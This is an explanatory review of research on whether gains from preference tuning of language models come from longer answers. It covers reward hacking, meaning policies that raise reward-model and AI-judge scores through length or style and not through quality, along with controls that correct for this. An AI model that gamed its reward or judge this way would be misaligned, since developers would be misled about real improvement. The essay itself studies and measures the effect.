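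| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 59, 94 | 203, 257 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is uncertain because few length bands contain answers from both before and after training, which is the positivity problem again. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger KL penalty, the term in PPO that discourages a model from moving away from its starting point. Answers then averaged 120 tokens, and the share not due to length was 15.1%, still small. The share for Stack is high because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

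The bands also measure the reward model's score, not quality. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with human preferences 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The 2.0% therefore describes how PPO increased the reward, and is weak evidence of how much the answers improved.

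### A reward for length alone

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An answer of the target length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. For comparison, the researchers removed the KL penalty. In a control with no further training, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, compared each system with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset.

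| System | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the length reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites this result for the broader claim that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat models.

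The longest-of-eight control is a good reason to doubt that broader claim. On WebGPT, the longest samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern on RLCD is similar. If the panel had rewarded only length, the longer answers should have won more often.

Training towards length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty contributed. Repetitive text would take the model far from its starting point, so the penalty may push the model to write more descriptive answers instead. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where the answers were much longer but won little more than half the time.

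On Stack, however, choosing the longest sample achieved almost the whole gain, even though Stack had the largest share of reward not due to length in the length-band analysis. A gain in reward is evidently different from a gain in the panel's preference, so the length share of one can't be used as an estimate of the other's.

Another weakness is that the panel may favor length more than GPT-4 alone does, because it includes GPT-3.5, one of the judges that rewarded repeated lists in the 2023 padding test.

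### Training without the extra length

If length accounted for most of the gain, training that keeps answers short should lose most of it. Singhal and colleagues tried several such changes and compared the resulting models with standard PPO. On WebGPT, the starting model won 42% of the time against standard PPO. Rescaling the rewards to a steady average and spread shortened answers from 230 tokens to 128, but the model still won 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens had added almost nothing to the win rate. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, yet the model won just 41% of the time, close to the starting model's 37%.

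For Stack, Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer answers were no more likely than shorter ones to be preferred. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the 203 before PPO, and beat the standard PPO model's 57% of the time. The panel may have preferred them partly because they were finished. The standard model's answers averaged 257 tokens under a limit of 256, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit, and the examples in the paper break off mid-sentence.

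The same idea works for DPO, although it has no separate reward model to adjust. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in its training data. The preferred answers in that data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

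Park and colleagues start from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF and subtract a cost α for every token:

expected reward − α · length − β · (KL divergence from the starting model)

Following DPO's usual derivation then gives a new loss for each pair, where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one:

loss = −log logistic( Δ + α (length of w − length of l) )

Δ, DPO's usual margin, is β times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The added term makes a pair count for less when the preferred answer is longer. With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 50 tokens, the term is 0.5. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the pair has a weight of 0.38 if the preferred answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter, compared with 0.5 in both cases without the term.

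They tested this length-regularised DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. The answers were much shorter than with plain DPO, and the win rate did not change by a statistically significant amount on either dialogue or summarisation.

Comparing models trained with different values of β, which controls how far a model may move from its starting point, is a more useful way to measure the value of training. A plain DPO model with a high β stays close to its starting point and writes fairly short answers. Length-regularised models with a lower β wrote answers of the same average length, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation. More extensive preference tuning therefore raised win rates without increasing average length. The lengths match only on average, so the models could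 still have distributed their words differently across prompts.

### Training on the longest examples

Instruction tuning raises a similar question, because models learn to write longer answers from some datasets than from others. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on all 52,000.

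People preferred the model trained on the long examples. On 100 prompts the researchers collected 425 votes, and that model won 71.0% of them. The instructions told voters to disregard length, but nothing guarantees that they managed to. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the difference was hardly visible:

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% | 586 |
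| The 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| The 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% | 1,732 |
| The same, with noise added in training | 7.88% | 1,801 |

Tripling the length of the answers raised the win rate by 0.42 points, less than the sampling error. But at win rates this close to zero, even a clear improvement adds few points.

The rise from 3.16% to 7.88% came with almost no change in length, so length can't explain it. The researchers produced it by having GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite each training response, then adding NEFTune, which puts random noise into the model's internal representation of the input during fine-tuning. Style might explain the rise, because the rewriting prompt included suggestions to add bullet points and adjust the level of detail, and a GPT judge may favour answers written in the style of another GPT model.

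Zhao and colleagues also tried to compare models at similar lengths. They stopped the models trained on other Alpaca data from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is likely to make its answers worse, so this test favours their model. With Mistral-7B they controlled length by prompting, which is fairer. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples, although its answers averaged 184 tokens and those of the model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197.

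A third test doubled the maximum answer length. The best Llama model's average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but its win rate stayed at 7.83%. At about four characters per token, the whole increase in length could come from one answer in twelve running on to the new limit. Such answers were probably losing already, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary differences in length.

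### What leaderboard shifts can say about tuning

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of 19 March 2024 seems to show directly how much preference tuning depends on length. Dubois and colleagues report that correcting for length mostly raised proprietary models and that open models with RLHF lost the most places. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

| System | Average characters | Raw | LC |
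|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |

Snorkel-Mistral, a preference-tuned open model, led GPT-4 (0613) by 19.1 points before the correction for length and trailed it by 0.2 after. This comparison doesn't measure how much preference tuning improved Snorkel-Mistral, because it includes no untuned version of either model. The two systems have different base models and typical response lengths, and OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

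The Snorkel system also generated 16 answers to each instruction and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. Some of the length of its answers may come from that selection and not from training. Another entry, Samba-CoE, appears both with and without best-of-16 selection, so comparing the two versions indicates how much selection alone might do. With selection, its raw win rate rose from 21.8% to 27.0% and its LC win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, while its answers grew from 1,469 to 1,578 characters.

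Changes in rank are even harder to interpret. Guanaco-13B fell twelve places, more than Snorkel-Mistral's eight, although its LC win rate was only half a point below its raw win rate. Many weak models have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score can move a model by many places.

A shift on the leaderboard therefore reflects one system's answers relative to GPT-4 Turbo's. It is evidence about tuning only when the leaderboard also lists the model before it was tuned.

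### One model before and after preference tuning

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) supply such pairs in *SimPO*. They applied different preference-tuning methods to several 7- to 9-billion-parameter models and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their own method, SimPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the sum, so that length has less influence on training. CPO is an earlier variant of DPO that uses the sum, and R-DPO is Park and colleagues' length-regularised version. The gains in log-odds are calculated from the published win rates.

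| Starting model and method | Raw, before and after | LC, before and after | Raw gain, log-odds | LC gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT, DPO | 6.2%, 12.5% | 8.4%, 15.1% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT, R-DPO | 6.2%, 12.8% | 8.4%, 17.4% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT, SimPO | 6.2%, 20.8% | 8.4%, 21.5% | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 14.7%, 24.9% | 17.1%, 26.8% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
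| Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO | 14.7%, 28.8% | 17.1%, 23.8% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 14.7%, 34.8% | 17.1%, 32.1% | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 25.3%, 37.9% | 26.0%, 40.3% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 25.3%, 40.5% | 26.0%, 44.7% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 38.1%, 65.9% | 51.1%, 72.4% | 1.14 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain remains after length control in eight of the nine rows. The exception is CPO, which loses about half of its gain. For Llama 3 the gain is larger after the correction, because its answers became slightly shorter while its win rate rose. They averaged 1,899 characters at the start, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Gemma's answers grew by 262 characters, and about four-fifths of its gain in log-odds remains.

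Only the first three rows start from a model known to have had instruction tuning and no further training. Meng and colleagues note that the official Instruct models may have already been through the developers' own RLHF. If so, the other rows measure the effect of additional preference tuning, after some of the early gains and perhaps some of the early growth in length had occurred.

The results also vary with the training recipe. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports that DPO raised the LC win rate of a Mistral-7B-Instruct model from 19.0% to 20.3%, compared with a rise from 17.1% to 26.8% in Meng and colleagues' experiment. Results can also be miscopied between papers. *AlphaDPO* gives Gemma an LC win rate of 70.4% and a raw win rate of 66.9% after DPO, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) gives 66.9% for LC and 70.4% for raw. In other Gemma results the LC win rate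 is higher than the raw one, so the 2026 table probably has the two numbers reversed.

### Style in the remaining gain

Much of a gain that survives length control can still come from style. After SimPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had an LC win rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It would be surprising if a few hours of preference tuning had made such a small model better overall than GPT-4 Turbo. Human votes support a more modest improvement, since Gemma rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena as of September 2024.

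*AlphaDPO* provides a partial check with Arena-Hard, a benchmark that can adjust its scores for style as well as length. In one setting, DPO raised the raw score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.4% to 31.2%, and the style-controlled score rose slightly more, from 22.1% to 31.9%. In another setting with the same starting scores, the raw score reached 33.9%. Most of that gain remained after length control (31.5%), but only about a third remained after style control (26.1%). The same model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled, from 24.0% to 51.9%.

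Changing the training method can shorten answers without lowering the raw win rate. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, added length normalisation to a DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dividing each answer's implicit reward by its length. Answers shrank from 2,169 to 1,942 characters and the raw win rate stayed at about 42%, while the LC win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. However, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which found that DPO lengthened answers by 10–40%, also found that R-DPO held length down well when training began from a base model but gave a comparatively weak LC win rate.

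### A small model with no clear gain

A study of a much smaller model seems to support the pessimistic view. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) applied eight preference-tuning methods to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the original AlpacaEval baseline, text-davinci-003, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

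DPO raised the raw win rate from 32.9% to 34.4% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.4% to 15.0%. Six of the eight methods raised the raw win rate, and seven lowered the length-controlled win rate, though one of those drops was only 0.02 points. Yao and colleagues attribute the divergence to the judge's preference for longer answers.

The changes are too small to be conclusive. Yao and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is larger than either of DPO's changes. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method is compared with the same measurement of the starting model. If that one LC score were a point too high, most of the methods would appear to have made the model worse. Yao and colleagues also don't report answer lengths, which would show whether the tuned models wrote more. The safest reading is that preference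 tuning did little for this model on either measure.

### Newer and larger models

Answers still get longer during preference tuning unless developers prevent it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes a rapid rise in length during RLHF. The developers countered this with a bonus for answers shorter than others to the same prompt.

The clearest recent sign that the gains don't depend on longer answers comes from Qwen3-8B. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The average answer on Arena-Hard doubled, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version of GRPO that scales rewards down for longer answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8. Its gains were comparable to or larger than those of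 ordinary GRPO. Average length can't explain the 15.6-point rise, because it grew by only seven tokens, but formatting or a better match with the judge's preferences could still explain part of it.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-4B. Its length-limited method scored close to training on quality alone, which produced much longer answers. It also beat two other ways of limiting length. The methods ranked in the same order after a length correction and with a second judge.

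*GIFT* (2025) covers a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, but its evidence is less convincing. Its new training method reached an LC win rate of 61.4% with answers averaging 3,327 tokens, compared with 53.1% and 2,369 tokens for GRPO. The paper treats the LC score as confirmation that quality improved. But AlpacaEval's baseline answers average 2,049 characters, perhaps 500 tokens. If the reported lengths are in tokens, hardly any answer would be shorter than the baseline's, and the length correction would rely almost entirely on extrapolation. The paper also compares two trained models, so the difference doesn't measure the gain over the starting model.

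The source of the training preferences also matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule that prefers the larger model's answer, and it did poorly on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure. The researchers attribute the low score to the length correction. But a perfect correction wouldn't penalise length itself, so the score could equally mean that the model learned from GPT-4o's labels to write longer answers but not better ones.

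None of these newer experiments repeats Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward or their longest-of-eight control. The control would take little compute to run on a current model, since it needs no training, only a judge and extra samples from the starting model.
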